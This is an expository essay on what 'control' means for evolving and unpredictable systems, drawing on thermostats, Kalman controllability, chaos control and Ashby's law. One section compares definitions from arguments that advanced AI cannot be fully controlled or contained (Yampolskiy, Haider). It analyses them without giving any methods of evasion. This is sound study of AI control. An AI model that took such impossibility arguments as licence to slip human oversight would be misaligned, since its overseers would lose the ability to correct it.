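# Defining control for systems that evolve and cannot be predicted

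## The question and the terms needed to answer it

The question is whether anything can reliably steer a system whose workings change along the way. The physicist Nigel Goldenfeld asked it in one sentence, which is also his title, *Is it possible to control a system capable of evolving?* (Edge, 2018). The website Edge put one question a year to scientists and writers, and that year it asked them for "the last question". Edge published Goldenfeld's sentence without a definition of "control" or an answer.

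In engineering, controlling a system means acting on it to bring it to a desired condition or keep it there. Engineers have had a mathematical theory of control since 1868, when James Clerk Maxwell analysed the centrifugal governor, a spinning device that keeps a machine's speed steady. They developed the theory through work on aircraft, guided missiles and heating systems. These systems wear out, but the laws that govern them mostly stay the same. Nobody can assume this of bacterial populations or tumours, because they can evolve.

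Physicists also use "evolve" for any change over time. In that sense a swinging pendulum evolves, and the answer to the question is trivially yes. Goldenfeld almost certainly did not mean this, because an earlier paper with the microbiologist Carl Woese, *Life is physics* (2010), described biological evolution as a process whose rules change as it runs.

In the strict sense, controlling a system means being able to bring it to any chosen state with certainty. No one can do this with a population of bacteria, because mutations arise at least partly by chance. Interventions in biological systems also inevitably provoke an evolutionary response, according to Goldenfeld and Woese. Their examples include antibiotic resistance genes that have spread across distantly related bacteria, tumours that evolve under chemical treatment, and HIV, which can adapt faster than doctors can treat it. It therefore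 seems that no evolving system can be controlled in this sense.

On a loose reading, the answer is just as quickly yes. Farmers breed crops, and chemists now do something similar with molecules. Quanta Magazine's *Quantized Columns* (2023) describes directed evolution, the method for which Frances Arnold shared the 2018 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. The chemist mutates a protein, measures how well each variant does some job, such as breaking down sugar, keeps the promising ones, and repeats the process until one does the job much better than the original. She chooses the job and which variants survive, but she need not choose the mutations. If choosing survivors is enough for control, people have controlled evolution for as long as they have farmed. But a farmer who sprays a field with weedkiller also changes which plants survive, and may end up with weeds that the spray no longer kills. A definition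 that counts this as controlling the weeds' evolution is too loose.

### Causing, predicting and influencing

The philosopher Daniel Dennett (2019), in *Autonomy, Consciousness, and Freedom*, held that causation and control are different, and cited ballistic trajectories and remote control as evidence. A rifle bullet follows a ballistic trajectory. By aiming and pulling the trigger, the shooter causes the bullet's flight and the hole in the target, but does not control the bullet during its flight, because nobody can correct its path if a gust pushes it sideways. The pilot of a remote-controlled drone also causes its movement, but can see it drift and steer it back.

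Prediction is also possible without any control. An astronomer can predict to the second when an eclipse will begin but cannot delay it. It is harder to say whether control is possible without prediction.

Influence is closer to control and easier to mistake for it. To influence an outcome is to make it more or less likely, without necessarily being able to choose it. Someone who puts up an anti-smoking poster influences how many people smoke but cannot choose the number. tsvibt (2022) tries out several definitions of control and notices that, under some of them, a message would control its reader whenever the reader revised a belief on receiving it. tsvibt calls this "a little counterintuitive" but allows that it might be right. The argument against counting this as control is that a single message resembles the bullet. A sender who can see how the reader took the first message and adapt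 a second one accordingly has a much better claim to control.

### One house and its thermostat

A heated house illustrates most of the terms. Its state is a full description of it at one moment, such as the air temperature and whether the boiler is on. The state space is the set of all states it could be in. The controller is whatever acts on the system to bring about or keep a wanted condition, here the thermostat and boiler together. A disturbance is any influence that the controller does not determine, such as a cold night or an open door. The goal set consists of the states that count as success, here those with an air temperature between 19 and 21 °C.

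The thermostat measures the air temperature, switches the boiler on when the reading falls too low and off when it climbs too high, and then measures again. This is called feedback, which means choosing the next action based on what the last one led to. A boiler on a simple timer has no feedback, so it burns for the same hours in a mild week as in a frost. In that respect it is more like the rifle than the drone. Regulation means keeping a system within an acceptable range despite disturbances, as the thermostat does.

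How much detail a "full description" needs depends on its purpose. A physicist could in principle describe the air in an office by the position and velocity of every molecule, about 10²⁵ of them by the estimate in *Prediction* (2010), while a thermostat uses a single number, the temperature. Almost anybody can control the room's average temperature, even though nobody can control the path of a chosen molecule across it, so anyone making a claim about control has to specify which description they are using.

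The house also has rules, which give the next state from the present one. A rough version is

C · dT/dt = P·u − k·(T − O)

where T is the temperature indoors and O the temperature outdoors, P is the power of the boiler, u is 1 when the boiler is on and 0 when it is off, k is the heat that leaks out for each degree of difference, and C is the heat it takes to warm the house by one degree. The controller chooses u and nothing else. If the boiler never switches off, the house settles at O + P/k. With a boiler of 10 kilowatts and a leak of 0.25 kilowatts per degree, that is 40 degrees warmer than outdoors, which is ample in most winters.

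### Three grades of change

Usually only the state changes. The temperature rises and falls while the equation and the numbers in it stay the same. Even then, a system's behaviour can be complicated. *Evolutionary Systems Thinking* (2026), a paper on system dynamics (the modelling of stocks, flows and feedback loops), notes that conventional models of this type can oscillate, collapse, or settle into any of several resting patterns within a structure that the modeller specified in advance. Complicated behaviour therefore doesn't prove that a system evolves in the sense that makes Goldenfeld's question difficult.

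The numbers in the rules can also drift. Suppose damp gets into the insulation and k gradually rises from 0.25 to 0.4. The equation has the same form, but the boiler can now keep the house at most 25 degrees warmer than outdoors. On a −10 °C night, the house reaches only 15 °C, even though the thermostat works perfectly and the boiler runs constantly.

Finally, the rules or the possible states can change. Suppose the owner knocks through a wall and adds a glass conservatory. The temperature indoors now depends on sunshine and on the temperature of a second room, and the old equation includes neither. The state space has gained a dimension. An evolving system is one whose rules of change or possible states change over time. In the house, the owner makes these changes from outside, whereas in a living population they arise from the population's own history.

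Researchers on open-ended evolution, which keeps producing novelty without settling down, grade change in a similar way. They distinguish a model, such as a set of equations, from a metamodel, the concepts used to write the model. *Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (Abramsky, Banzhaf and colleagues, 2025) takes up an earlier scheme of Banzhaf's in which variation stays inside the model, a stronger kind of novelty changes the model, and the strongest changes the metamodel. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* (2024) applies the scheme to economics. When a person becomes more averse to risk, only the value of a parameter changes. Some novelties require economists to add a variable, and the strongest require them to change the underlying theory. This scheme groups changes in the state with changes in the parameters, and it splits changes in the rules into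 two grades. For control, the distinction between state and parameters is worth keeping because, as the damp house shows, a controller that copes with every swing in the state can fail when a parameter changes.

Any such grading depends on the starting model. Once the model includes the conservatory, a hot afternoon there is ordinary variation. Banzhaf and his co-authors judged novelty against the current model, while *Evolutionary Innovations and Where to Find Them* (2018) prefers the model that applied when the system began. For a controller, the original model is usually more informative, because a thermostat designed for the old house does not work any better when a physicist writes a better model of the new one.

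### Four sources of unpredictability

People call a system unpredictable for several reasons, and the reasons do not all create the same difficulty for a controller.

One obstacle to prediction is chance. In a classic experiment, Salvador Luria and Max Delbrück exposed the bacterium *E. coli* to viruses and examined how the number of resistant mutants varied. It varied as expected if the mutations had arisen at random before the viruses arrived, which seemed to rule out mutation in response to them. Goldenfeld and Woese, who retell the experiment, add that biologists have since reported mechanisms by which stress alters how often mutations occur and where in the genome they fall. Even so, when chance is the only obstacle, an observer can often estimate probabilities, and a controller can plan around them.

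A deterministic system can be unpredictable because it is sensitive to tiny differences in its starting state. *Prediction* gives the example of molecules in an office, each of which follows a chaotic path that "loses predictability after a few inter-molecular collisions". In a chaotic system, a small error ε in measuring the starting state grows to roughly ε·e^(λt) after time t, where λ is a constant of the system. A forecast therefore stays within a tolerance Δ for a time of about (1/λ)·ln(Δ/ε). Because of the logarithm, measuring ten times as precisely extends this time by about 2.3/λ, however precise the original measurement was.

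Even exact knowledge of the starting state may not help, because there may be no shortcut to computing the outcome. The standard examples are cellular automata, rows of black or white cells in which a simple rule determines each new row from the colours of neighbouring cells in the row before. The physicist Stephen Wolfram argued that for some of these automata, no method of finding the millionth row is essentially quicker than working through all the rows before it. He named this property computational irreducibility. In *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems*, Israeli and Goldenfeld merged cells into blocks and looked for a new automaton that reproduces the large-scale behaviour without the fine detail. They found that some irreducible automata are predictable at this coarser level. Their result comes from very simple one-dimensional systems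 with fixed rules, so it does not by itself show that the same is true of organisms.

The remaining source is possibilities that nobody can list beforehand. *The use of knowledge in open-ended systems* contrasts known unknowns, such as which of its six faces a die will show, with the unknown unknowns that open-ended evolution generates. An observer cannot assign a probability to an outcome of the second kind because it is missing from her list of possible outcomes. Better instruments and faster computers do not add it to the list.

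### The form of a control claim

A control claim is a statement that A can keep or bring B within a named goal set, against named disturbances, with a named probability, for a named time. Write G for the goal set, D for the disturbances, p for the probability, τ for the time and x(t) for the state of B at time t. To say that A can keep B within G is to say that A has a way of acting such that, for every course of disturbances in D,

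Pr[ x(t) is in G at every moment from 0 to τ ] ≥ p.

"Bring" requires only that x(t) enter G at some moment before τ. The order of the parts matters because A needs one way of acting that works for every course of disturbances on the list, without knowing in advance which will come. That way of acting may include feedback, so the actions can differ from one night to the next.

For the dry house, with its leak of 0.25 kilowatts per degree, the blanks might read as follows. The figures are only an illustration.

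| Blank | Entry for the thermostat | A change that makes the claim false |
|---|---|---|
| A, the controller | thermostat with a 10-kilowatt boiler | the same thermostat with a 5-kilowatt boiler |
| B, the system | air in the living room | air in the unheated garage |
| Goal set | 19 to 21 °C | exactly 20 °C |
| Disturbances | −10 to 15 °C outdoors, visitors, doors that open and close | the same, and a two-day power cut in a frost |
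| Probability | 95 per cent | 100 per cent |
| Time | one winter | a hundred years |

The question "Is it controlled?" has no answer until someone specifies what the claim covers, such as which disturbances count. For example, one neighbour says that the temperature in a house is under control, while another, thinking of a power cut, says that it is not. They agree on all the facts about the house, and both are right because they are making different claims.

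An entry can also be so broad that the claim becomes uninformative. With a goal set of −50 to 60 °C, the claim is true, but it would be true even without the thermostat.

The rifle example shows that a control claim must specify when its time period begins as well as how long it lasts. If the period begins before the shot, a good marksman may well be able to land a bullet within a hand's breadth of the bull's-eye, against light wind, nineteen times in twenty. The same control claim is false if the period begins just after the shot, because he can no longer affect the bullet. Dennett's contrast concerns the later period.

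Goldenfeld's sentence specifies only the type of B. For a particular evolving system, one can try to specify more. For example, a hospital might aim to keep resistant strains below one infection in a hundred for ten years, with a probability of 90 per cent, despite the usual traffic of patients. The goal set and the list of disturbances are harder to write here than they were for the house. The goal set is chosen from a state space that may gain new states within the ten years, and the list may have to cover disturbances that nobody can yet name.

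## The strict definition of control

Control engineers define strict control precisely as controllability, a concept Rudolf Kalman introduced around 1960. A system is controllable if, for any starting state and any final state, some input takes it from the first to the second in finite time. An input is whatever the controller can choose, such as a push or a valve setting.

Under the strict definition, the goal set is a single state, there are no disturbances, and the system must reach that state with a probability of 100 per cent in a finite time of any length. This must hold for every possible goal state, so an owner who can bring a house to 20 °C but not to 60 °C has not shown that the house is controllable.

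### The rank test

Engineers can often check for controllability with one short calculation. It works for linear systems, in which each new state is

x(k+1) = A·x(k) + B·u(k).

Here x(k) is the list of numbers that describe the state at step k, and u(k) is the input at that step. The matrix A describes how the state changes without input, and B describes how the input affects the state.

Take a cart on a straight track without friction, and record its position and speed once a second, in metres and metres per second. Left alone, the cart moves on by the distance its speed carries it and keeps that speed, so A = [[1,1],[0,1]]. The first row adds the speed to the position, and the second leaves the speed as it was. Suppose the operator's push changes only the speed, so that B = [0,1]. After two seconds the state is

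x(2) = A²·x(0) + AB·u(0) + B·u(1).

The first term is where the cart would be without any push, and the operator cannot affect it. She can add any multiple of AB, which is [1,1], and any multiple of B, which is [0,1]. These vectors point in different directions, so she can combine them to produce any change in position and speed. The matrix [B AB] therefore has rank 2, the number of independent directions among its columns.

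A linear system described by n numbers is controllable if and only if the matrix [B AB … Aⁿ⁻¹B] has rank n. Allowing more time does not make a system that fails this test controllable, because Aⁿ and all higher powers of A are linear combinations of the lower powers, so extra steps add no new directions.

The operator sets u(0) = 10 and u(1) = −10 to move the cart from rest at the zero mark to rest at the ten-metre mark. The first push gives the cart a speed of 10 metres per second, which carries it ten metres in the next second, and the second push stops it.

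If, instead of a push, a device shifts the cart along the track without changing its speed, then B = [1,0] and AB = [1,0]. The two columns are identical, so the rank is 1 and the cart is not controllable. If it starts at 3 metres per second, the device can never change that speed.

Even so, the operator of this second cart can have it at the ten-metre mark at every reading, for as long as she likes, by shifting it back three metres every second. The operator of the first cart can bring it to the ten-metre mark at a speed of three metres per second, but she can't keep it there, because a second later it will be at thirteen metres whatever she does. Kalman's definition concerns reaching a state, not staying in it, so the test would mislead someone who only wants to hold the cart's position. Engineers have a separate term, output controllability, for the ability to bring selected quantities,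 such as the position alone, to any chosen value.

The definition also doesn't require feedback. The operator can calculate the pushes of 10 and −10 before the cart moves and never look at it again, so she is more like Dennett's rifleman than his drone pilot.

### Dennett's definition

Dennett gave a general definition of control in an early book on free will, *Elbow Room* (1984). In paraphrase, A controls B if A can drive B into any state A wants within B's normal range. This resembles Kalman's definition in ordinary words, but it is easier to satisfy.

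Dennett's definition is less strict than Kalman's mainly because it covers only a system's normal range of states. A driver controls a car even though she cannot make it fly or travel at 900 kilometres an hour, because cars do not normally do these things. Under Kalman's definition, a single unreachable state in the model is enough to refute a claim of control. Dennett's definition requires someone to decide what is normal, and people can disagree. A racing driver and a learner, for example, might choose different normal ranges for the same car.

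A's wants narrow the requirement further. Whether a driver could park the car across a railway line matters little if nobody would ever want it there. The natural reading is that A could also have got a different state, had she wanted it. If only her current wants counted, a person could gain control of the weather by wanting whatever the forecast predicts. The condition fits thermostats awkwardly, because a thermostat has no literal wants and the temperature on the dial has to stand in for them.

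The word "can" makes the definition less strict about failure. We say a good driver can park in a tight space even if she touches the kerb one time in thirty. But "can" is also stricter than Kalman's definition in one respect. Kalman's definition requires only that a suitable input exists. Every combination lock has a combination that opens it, but a thief who doesn't know the combination can't open the lock in the ordinary sense of "can".

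The glossary entry *Control* in Principia Cybernetica Web includes two definitions that are looser still. Arbib defines control as choosing inputs so that a system changes "in (or close to) some desired way", so an approximate result counts. Krippendorff's definition says that any one-way communication involves control of the receiver by the sender, so even the anti-smoking poster would count.

### "Full" and "complete" control of AI

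Several writers argue that nobody could control a sufficiently advanced AI. Some of their definitions of control are much stricter than others, so a conclusion that follows from one need not follow from another.

Yampolskiy (2022), in *On the Controllability of Artificial Intelligence*, argues that advanced AI "cannot be fully controlled". His main concern is a hypothetical machine that is far more intelligent than people and keeps improving itself. He distinguishes four types of control, using the example of a self-driving car. Under explicit control, the car stops as soon as a passenger tells it to, even in the middle of a highway. Under implicit control, it pulls over at the first safe place. Under aligned control, it guesses that the passenger wants a toilet and drives to a rest stop. Under delegated control, it doesn't wait for orders, and stops at a gym because it has judged that the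 passenger needs the exercise.

Yampolskiy then claims to prove that none of the four types can combine safety and control with 100 per cent certainty. He argues against explicit control with a paradox in which someone orders the machine to disobey, and it violates the order whether it obeys or not. He objects to delegated control because the machine is in charge rather than the human. He treats the two middle types as compromises that guarantee neither safety nor control.

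The paradox shows only that no agent, human or machine, can carry out every order that can be put into words. It does not arise under Kalman's definition, where a goal is a state of the system, because "disobey" does not name a state. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) excludes impossible goals by defining control as the ability to set "plausibly attainable" goals and reliably achieve them. The argument about delegated control is more serious because it does not depend on a paradoxical order. If a machine decides what is good for people and acts on that decision, they may be well looked after without being in control.

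Haider's *The Impossibility of AI Containment* defines "complete control" as being able to predict fully what an AI will do and ensuring that it meets the safety requirements in every possible scenario. Haider's case against such control relies partly on computer science results about questions that no program can answer in every instance, and on the difficulty of writing moral rules that cover situations nobody anticipated.

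This definition does not require steering. Someone who seals a stone in a box can predict what it will do and ensure that it hurts nobody, so he has almost complete control of it even if he never moves it. Kalman's definition, by contrast, requires the ability to move the system anywhere and does not mention safety.

*Impossibility Results in AI* (Brcic and Yampolskiy, 2021), a survey of theorems about what AI cannot do, gives a much looser definition, in which system A controls system B if A can influence B "to achieve A's desired subset of state space". The definition includes no probability, time limit or list of disturbances. A state here is a condition of the whole universe, not only of B, so A may control B for the sake of B's effects on something else.

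| Definition | What A must be able to achieve | Against what | How surely |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yampolskiy, full control | control, which for the explicit type means obedience to any order, together with safety | the worst case | 100 per cent |
| Haider, complete control | full prediction, and adherence to safety requirements | every possible scenario | with certainty |
| Kalman, controllability | any single state | nothing | with certainty |
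| Dennett, *Elbow Room* | any wanted state in B's normal range | not stated | as surely as "can" implies |
| Brcic and Yampolskiy, control | the set of states that A desires | not stated | not stated |

One definition is stronger than another if everything that satisfies the first also satisfies the second. Among the three definitions from the AI literature, Yampolskiy's full control is the strongest in most respects, because it requires both safety and obedience. But satisfying it doesn't guarantee satisfying Haider's definition, which also requires full prediction. The survey's definition is far weaker than either.

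The survey's definition is much weaker than Haider's. If a company has complete control of a machine in Haider's sense, and desires that the machine meet its safety requirements, then the company can bring about the states it desires, so it also has control in the survey's sense. Control in the survey's sense doesn't imply complete control, however. A shepherd who can get her dog to drive the sheep into a pen, as she desires, controls the dog in the survey's sense. But she can't predict every turn the dog will take, and a clap of thunder might make it bolt, so she fails both of Haider's conditions. Even if "achieve" meant "achieve with certainty", the survey's definition would still not require her to predict the dog's movements. A proof that complete control of AI is impossible therefore doesn't rule out people controlling AI the way the shepherd controls her dog.

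Brcic and Yampolskiy discuss guarantees under safety and robustness. They define safety as avoiding any departure from the desired states, which they say calls for worst-case guarantees, and robustness as staying within those states despite perturbations. They also state that control in their sense is not enough for safety, since people who are in control often make unsafe choices. Much of what Haider calls control is what they call safety. In the same survey, they judge that Yampolskiy's own arguments up to then had proven AI uncontrollable only "under degenerate conditions" and not rigorously.

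### What strictness buys

A strict definition of control makes short proofs possible, as David Wolpert's *Physical limits of inference* (2007) shows. The paper describes a device with a setting that someone can choose and a conclusion, Y, that is either yes or no. The device controls a quantity if, for every question of the form "does the quantity have this value?" and for either answer, some setting forces that answer to be true and makes Y match it. Control therefore requires both power over the quantity and correct information about it. Wolpert calls the power alone semi-control.

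It follows that no device controls itself. To control its own conclusion, Y, a device would need a setting at which it correctly answers the question "is Y no?". But answering yes makes Y yes, and answering no makes Y no, so either answer is wrong. A similar argument shows that two devices cannot control each other if someone can choose their settings independently. One would have a setting that makes their conclusions agree, and the other a setting that makes them differ. Someone could choose both settings at once, and the conclusions would then have to both agree and differ. Neither proof depends on what the devices are made of or how powerful they are. Because the definition of control is so demanding, these results don't show that people lack self-control in the everyday sense.

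Strict claims are also easy to refute. If an engineer claims that a cart is controllable, a critic needs to find only one state the cart cannot reach. A claim that someone "reliably" gets what she wants is much harder to refute. Chin and colleagues leave the meanings of "reliable" and "plausible" to the context and the people who set the goal. This lets their definition cover schools and governments as well as machines, but it also means that two people can agree on everything that happened in a classroom and still disagree about whether the teacher was in control.

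Guarantees can also be combined without loss. If a system can certainly get from one state to a second, and from the second to a third, then it can certainly get from the first to the third. If twenty parts of a machine are each certain to work, then all twenty are certain to work. But if each part works with a probability of 95 per cent and the parts fail independently, the chance that they all work is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. If nobody knows whether the failures are independent, the chance could be anything from 0 to 95 per cent.

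### What strictness costs

The rank test assumes that inputs can be as large as the operator likes, but real inputs have limits. Sometimes these limits only make the task take longer. Suppose the operator of the first cart can change its speed by at most 1 metre per second at each push. She can no longer bring it to rest at the ten-metre mark in two seconds, but she can do it in seven by speeding up gradually and then slowing down.

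In other systems, a limit makes some states unreachable. The heated house passes the rank test because the test allows the boiler to run at any power, including negative power, which would cool the rooms. With the real 10-kilowatt boiler and a steady 5 °C outdoors, the house can only reach temperatures between 5 and 45 °C. So even a house with a good thermostat is not controllable in the strict sense once the definition includes the boiler's limits. This doesn't matter to the occupants, who don't want a living room at 60 °C.

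Limits on control matter more when a system, left alone, moves further and further from its starting point. Suppose a patch of mould doubles in weight every day, after which a cleaner can scrape off at most one gram. If the patch starts at 0.9 grams, it shrinks to 0.8, 0.6 and 0.2 grams, and on the fourth day she removes the rest. If it starts at 1.1 grams, it grows to 1.2, 1.4 and 1.8 grams even though she scrapes off the full gram every day, and she never catches up. The growth rule is the same in both cases and the system passes the rank test, but she can get rid of the mould only if she starts while it weighs less than one gram.

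All these examples have fixed and fully known rules, so the difficulty doesn't come from evolution. Yampolskiy notes that perfect control may be unattainable even for relatively simple systems. He calls a fixed program that plays noughts and crosses "in every sense fully controllable", but few things people want to control are that simple. The strict definition therefore doesn't distinguish bacteria from ordinary cases such as the heated house. If unreachable states make an evolving population uncontrollable, they make the house uncontrollable too.

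Chin and colleagues object to engineering definitions for a similar reason. They argue that a teacher or a governing party can be in control without access to the kind of physical intervention these definitions require. An engineer could reply that Kalman intended controllability as a test of whether a designer's inputs can move every part of a model, not as a test of teachers, and that it works well for its intended purpose. The problem arises when someone takes a failure of controllability, which engineers meet all the time, as a sign that nobody is in control.

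### Tasks that need a guarantee

Defenders of the strict definition can accept all of this and still say that some tasks require a guarantee. One failure in twenty years is a nuisance in a thermostat but a disaster in a laboratory that stores smallpox. Yampolskiy makes this argument about machines that could threaten human existence, where he says "there is no such thing as partial safety". He compares AI safety with cryptography, where designers study the worst case because a system that withstands it can also withstand easier ones. He adds that people may get only one chance at the hardest case.

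The argument is stronger for a task with no end date, because a risk of failure that seems acceptable for one year can be unacceptable when it is repeated every year. If a safeguard has a 1 per cent chance of failing each year, independently of other years, the chance that it survives a century is 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37 per cent.

However, a guarantee may be unavailable even where it is needed. A proof about the cart is really about the equations that describe it, so it no longer applies if a wheel seizes. Yampolskiy similarly concedes that a worst-case analysis may miss unknown unknowns. Haider agrees with him that perfect control of a superintelligent machine is impossible, but recommends accepting a small error rate and concentrating on detecting and correcting unwanted behaviour. Yampolskiy regards anything short of complete safety as insufficient when humanity's existence is at stake.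 They disagree about how much risk is tolerable, which a definition of control cannot settle.

The argument also supports only part of the strict definition. A laboratory needs near-certainty that the virus stays inside, but it does not need to be able to bring the virus to any state it chooses. Sometimes a guarantee even requires that the controller be unable to reach certain states. Railway interlocks, for example, protect passengers by preventing a signaller from sending two trains onto the same stretch of track. Because the signaller cannot bring about that state, the railway is not controllable in Kalman's sense.

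## Whether control needs prediction

Haider's definition of complete control includes full prediction, so it makes every unpredictable system uncontrollable by definition. Under looser definitions, this conclusion needs an argument. The usual argument is that a controller must choose actions by their consequences, which she can't do if she can't predict the system. She does need some idea of what her actions will do. But people often call a system unpredictable because they can't forecast it far ahead, while choosing the next action may only require knowing roughly what will happen next.

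Chaotic systems are a good test, because small errors in them grow exponentially. Ott and Spano (1995), in *Controlling Chaos*, describe an apparent paradox. The sensitivity that rules out long-range prediction of these systems also lets people control them with tiny changes.

### Holding a chaotic system still

Ott, Grebogi and Yorke (1990), in an earlier paper called *Controlling Chaos*, showed how to keep a chaotic system in a regular motion by slightly adjusting one of its parameters. Boccaletti, Grebogi and colleagues (2000), in *The control of chaos*, explain the method with the logistic map,

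x(n+1) = r·x(n)·(1 − x(n)).

Here x is a number between 0 and 1, and r is the parameter. At r = 3.9, x jumps around without settling into any pattern. The constant λ, which measures how fast errors grow, is roughly 0.5 per step. Someone who knows x to within a millionth can therefore forecast it to within 0.1 for only about 23 steps.

One value of x, 1 − 1/r or about 0.744, reproduces itself. A system that starts exactly at this fixed point stays there, but the fixed point is unstable. The slope of the map there is 2 − r = −1.9, so if x is too high by a small error e, the next x will be too low by about 1.9e. The error nearly doubles and changes sign at each step.

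Now suppose that a controller can measure x and adjust r slightly at every step. Raising r by δ raises the next x by about 0.744 × 0.256 × δ, or 0.19δ. The next error is therefore about

−1.9·e + 0.19·δ,

and she can cancel it by making δ about 10 times e. If x is 0.01 too high and she does nothing, it will be about 0.019 too low at the next step. If she raises r from 3.9 to almost 4.0, it will be only 0.0009 too low. A second correction, about a tenth the size of the first and in the opposite direction, leaves an error of less than 0.00001. The errors do not vanish completely because the formula ignores small terms in e².

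If she may vary r only between 3.8 and 4.0, she can correct errors of up to about 0.01. She therefore waits until x comes that close to the fixed point before changing r. If x visited every part of the range from 0 to 1 equally often, which is only roughly true, it would land in this window about once in 50 steps. Halving the permitted change in r would halve the window and double the average wait.

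Nobody can forecast the length of a particular wait. Ott and colleagues found that waits follow an exponential distribution, so with an average wait of 50 steps, x has a 63 per cent chance of entering the window within 50 steps and a 95 per cent chance within 150. A claim to control this system therefore needs a probability and a time limit, even though the map is deterministic.

The controller never has to forecast more than one step ahead. Once she has the system under control, however, her corrections let anyone forecast it much further ahead, because x will still be close to 0.744 after a thousand steps if she keeps correcting it.

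Chaos also gives the controller more choice. A chaotic system typically contains infinitely many repeating motions, all of them unstable, and small corrections can stabilise any one of a large number of them. Ott and colleagues point out that if a system has settled into a stable repeating motion, small changes can only alter that motion slightly. To switch a chaotic system to a different motion, the controller stops correcting, waits until the system comes near the new target, and starts correcting again. She could also eliminate the chaos by lowering r to 2.0, but that would be a large change to the system, which the method is meant to avoid.

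Controlling one chaotic system can make another that depends on it more regular. *Persistence of Li-Yorke chaos in systems with relay* (2017) describes a simulation in which the logistic map, with r near 3.9, drives a second chaotic system. Corrections that held the map near its fixed point were enough to make the second system settle into an almost repeating motion.

### The magnetic ribbon

William Ditto and colleagues were the first to apply the method in a laboratory, in a 1990 experiment described by Boccaletti and colleagues. They clamped the lower end of a thin ribbon, 10 centimetres long and 3 millimetres wide, whose stiffness depended on the surrounding magnetic field. A field that oscillated 0.85 times a second made the ribbon sway chaotically. A sensor measured the ribbon's position once per oscillation, and the experimenters adjusted the steady part of the field in response.

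The ribbon repeated the same sway for more than 200,000 oscillations, or about 64 hours, with adjustments of at most 9 per cent. The team also held it in a motion that repeated every two oscillations. They worked from recorded positions and did not need equations for the ribbon's motion. One series had 2,350 points, which take about 45 minutes to collect at that rate of oscillation.

This is strong evidence that control doesn't require long-range prediction, at least for a simple system under laboratory conditions. A few numbers are enough to describe the ribbon's motion, and the experimenters used coils to cancel the Earth's magnetic field. But *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (2015) also lists successful experiments using the same method on an electronic circuit, a laser, a heated loop of fluid and an oscillating chemical reaction.

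### What the method still needs

The controller has to measure the system repeatedly. She also has to know how it behaves near the target and how her adjustments change that behaviour. An article in *Naval Research Reviews* (1993) suggests that the effect of the adjustments is perhaps the hardest of these to learn, because she must first find a parameter she can change quickly. The article compares the method to balancing a baseball on a saddle by moving the saddle slightly. The person balancing the ball does not need to know where it would roll if it fell off.

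The target also has to be a motion that the system already passes close to. With r between 3.8 and 4.0, the controller can hold x steady at values from about 0.737 to 0.75 but not at 0.5, which would need r = 2. Reaching a state is easier than holding it. In *Using the sensitive dependence of chaos (the "butterfly effect") to direct trajectories*, Shinbrot, Ditto and colleagues (1992) used small adjustments to bring a chaotic system rapidly from an arbitrary starting state to any accessible state they chose. This still falls short of strict control, which requires reaching inaccessible states too.

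Disturbances must not be too large. In the logistic example, the controller can keep x in the window if the disturbance at each step is at most about 0.009. Larger disturbances will sometimes push x out of the window, and the controller then has to wait for it to return. Ott and colleagues regard the method as effective if this happens rarely enough that the system spends most of its time near the target.

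What the controller has learned about the system must also remain true. Rajarshi Roy's group stabilised a chaotically fluctuating laser, but in its strongly chaotic regime they lost control if a parameter such as the pump power changed after the output had become steady, and they had to readjust the controller. Later experimenters partly solved this by tracking the target as the parameter changed. The systems in all these experiments kept the same form, so the experiments don't show that the method would work on a system whose rules change.

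Finally, the controller has to act quickly. The computer in the ribbon experiment needed only about a thousandth of an oscillation to calculate and apply a correction. Alsing, Gavrielides and Kovanis (1994), in *History-dependent control of unstable periodic orbits*, handle systems that are as fast as the controller or faster by calculating each correction one or more cycles before it is due, which requires some prediction.

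Suppose that, in the logistic map, the controller's measurements are three steps old by the time she can act on them. An error of 0.001 in a measurement will have grown by a factor of 1.9³, to about 0.007, which is most of her window of 0.01. With a delay of four steps it will have grown to 0.013, which is outside the window, so the method fails. A controller therefore needs to predict the system, but only as far ahead as the delay between measuring it and affecting it.

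### How many responses a controller needs

Even a quick controller may have too few responses available. The main limit of this kind is the law of requisite variety, which the psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby presented in *An Introduction to Cybernetics* (1956). Cybernetics is the study of control and communication in machines and living things.

Suppose a photographer faces 16 possible levels of brightness, numbered 0 to 15, and has four filters, which reduce the brightness by 0, 4, 8 or 12 levels. She wants the light that reaches her film to vary as little as possible. If she uses the weakest filter for levels 0 to 3, the next for levels 4 to 7, and so on, the film receives only levels 0, 1, 2 and 3.

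She can't reduce this to three levels. With 16 levels of brightness and four filters, she must use at least one filter for four or more of the levels. Under the same filter, different levels outside give different levels at the film, so at least four outcomes remain. In general, D disturbances and R responses leave at least D/R outcomes. Taking logarithms to base 2 expresses the same limit in bits. A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. The photographer starts with 4 bits of variety and her filters can remove 2, which leaves 2.

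This argument relies on the assumption that different disturbances always lead to different outcomes under the same response. That assumption often fails. For example, thick walls keep a house at nearly the same temperature through many different gusts of wind, without any response from the thermostat. If each response could give the same outcome for up to two disturbances, the minimum in the photographer's case would fall from four outcomes to two.

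For this reason, Principia Cybernetica's *The Law of Requisite Variety* objects to Ashby's slogan that "only variety can destroy variety". It gives the example of a bacterium that can only increase or decrease the rate of its random movements, yet copes with an environment full of different foods and poisons. The objection is right about the slogan but does not refute the inequality, which holds whenever its assumption does. To apply the law to a real system, one has to find out how many disturbances the system absorbs by itself.

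The law also limits only the number of outcomes, not how good they are. If the photographer's filters reduced the brightness by 0, 1, 2 and 3 levels, she could still keep the outcomes to four, but they would be brightness levels 0, 4, 8 and 12, and many of her pictures would be overexposed. Having enough responses is necessary under Ashby's assumption, but it doesn't ensure that they are the right ones.

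### How much a controller needs to know

The photographer also needs to see how bright it is. In *Requisite variety and its implications for the control of complex systems* (1958), Ashby connected his law to a theorem by Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, about how much error a correction channel can remove. The physicists Hugo Touchette and Seth Lloyd later derived a limit that takes into account what the controller has measured. They expressed uncertainty as entropy, which is also measured in bits. A fair coin that has landed out of sight has an entropy of 1 bit, and a coin known to be heads has 0.

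In their *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control* (2000), the limit is

ΔH ≤ ΔH₀ + I.

Here ΔH is how much the controller reduces the system's entropy in one round of measuring and acting. ΔH₀ is the most entropy any action could remove without a measurement, whatever the starting probabilities, and I is the information that the controller's choice of action carries about the system's state.

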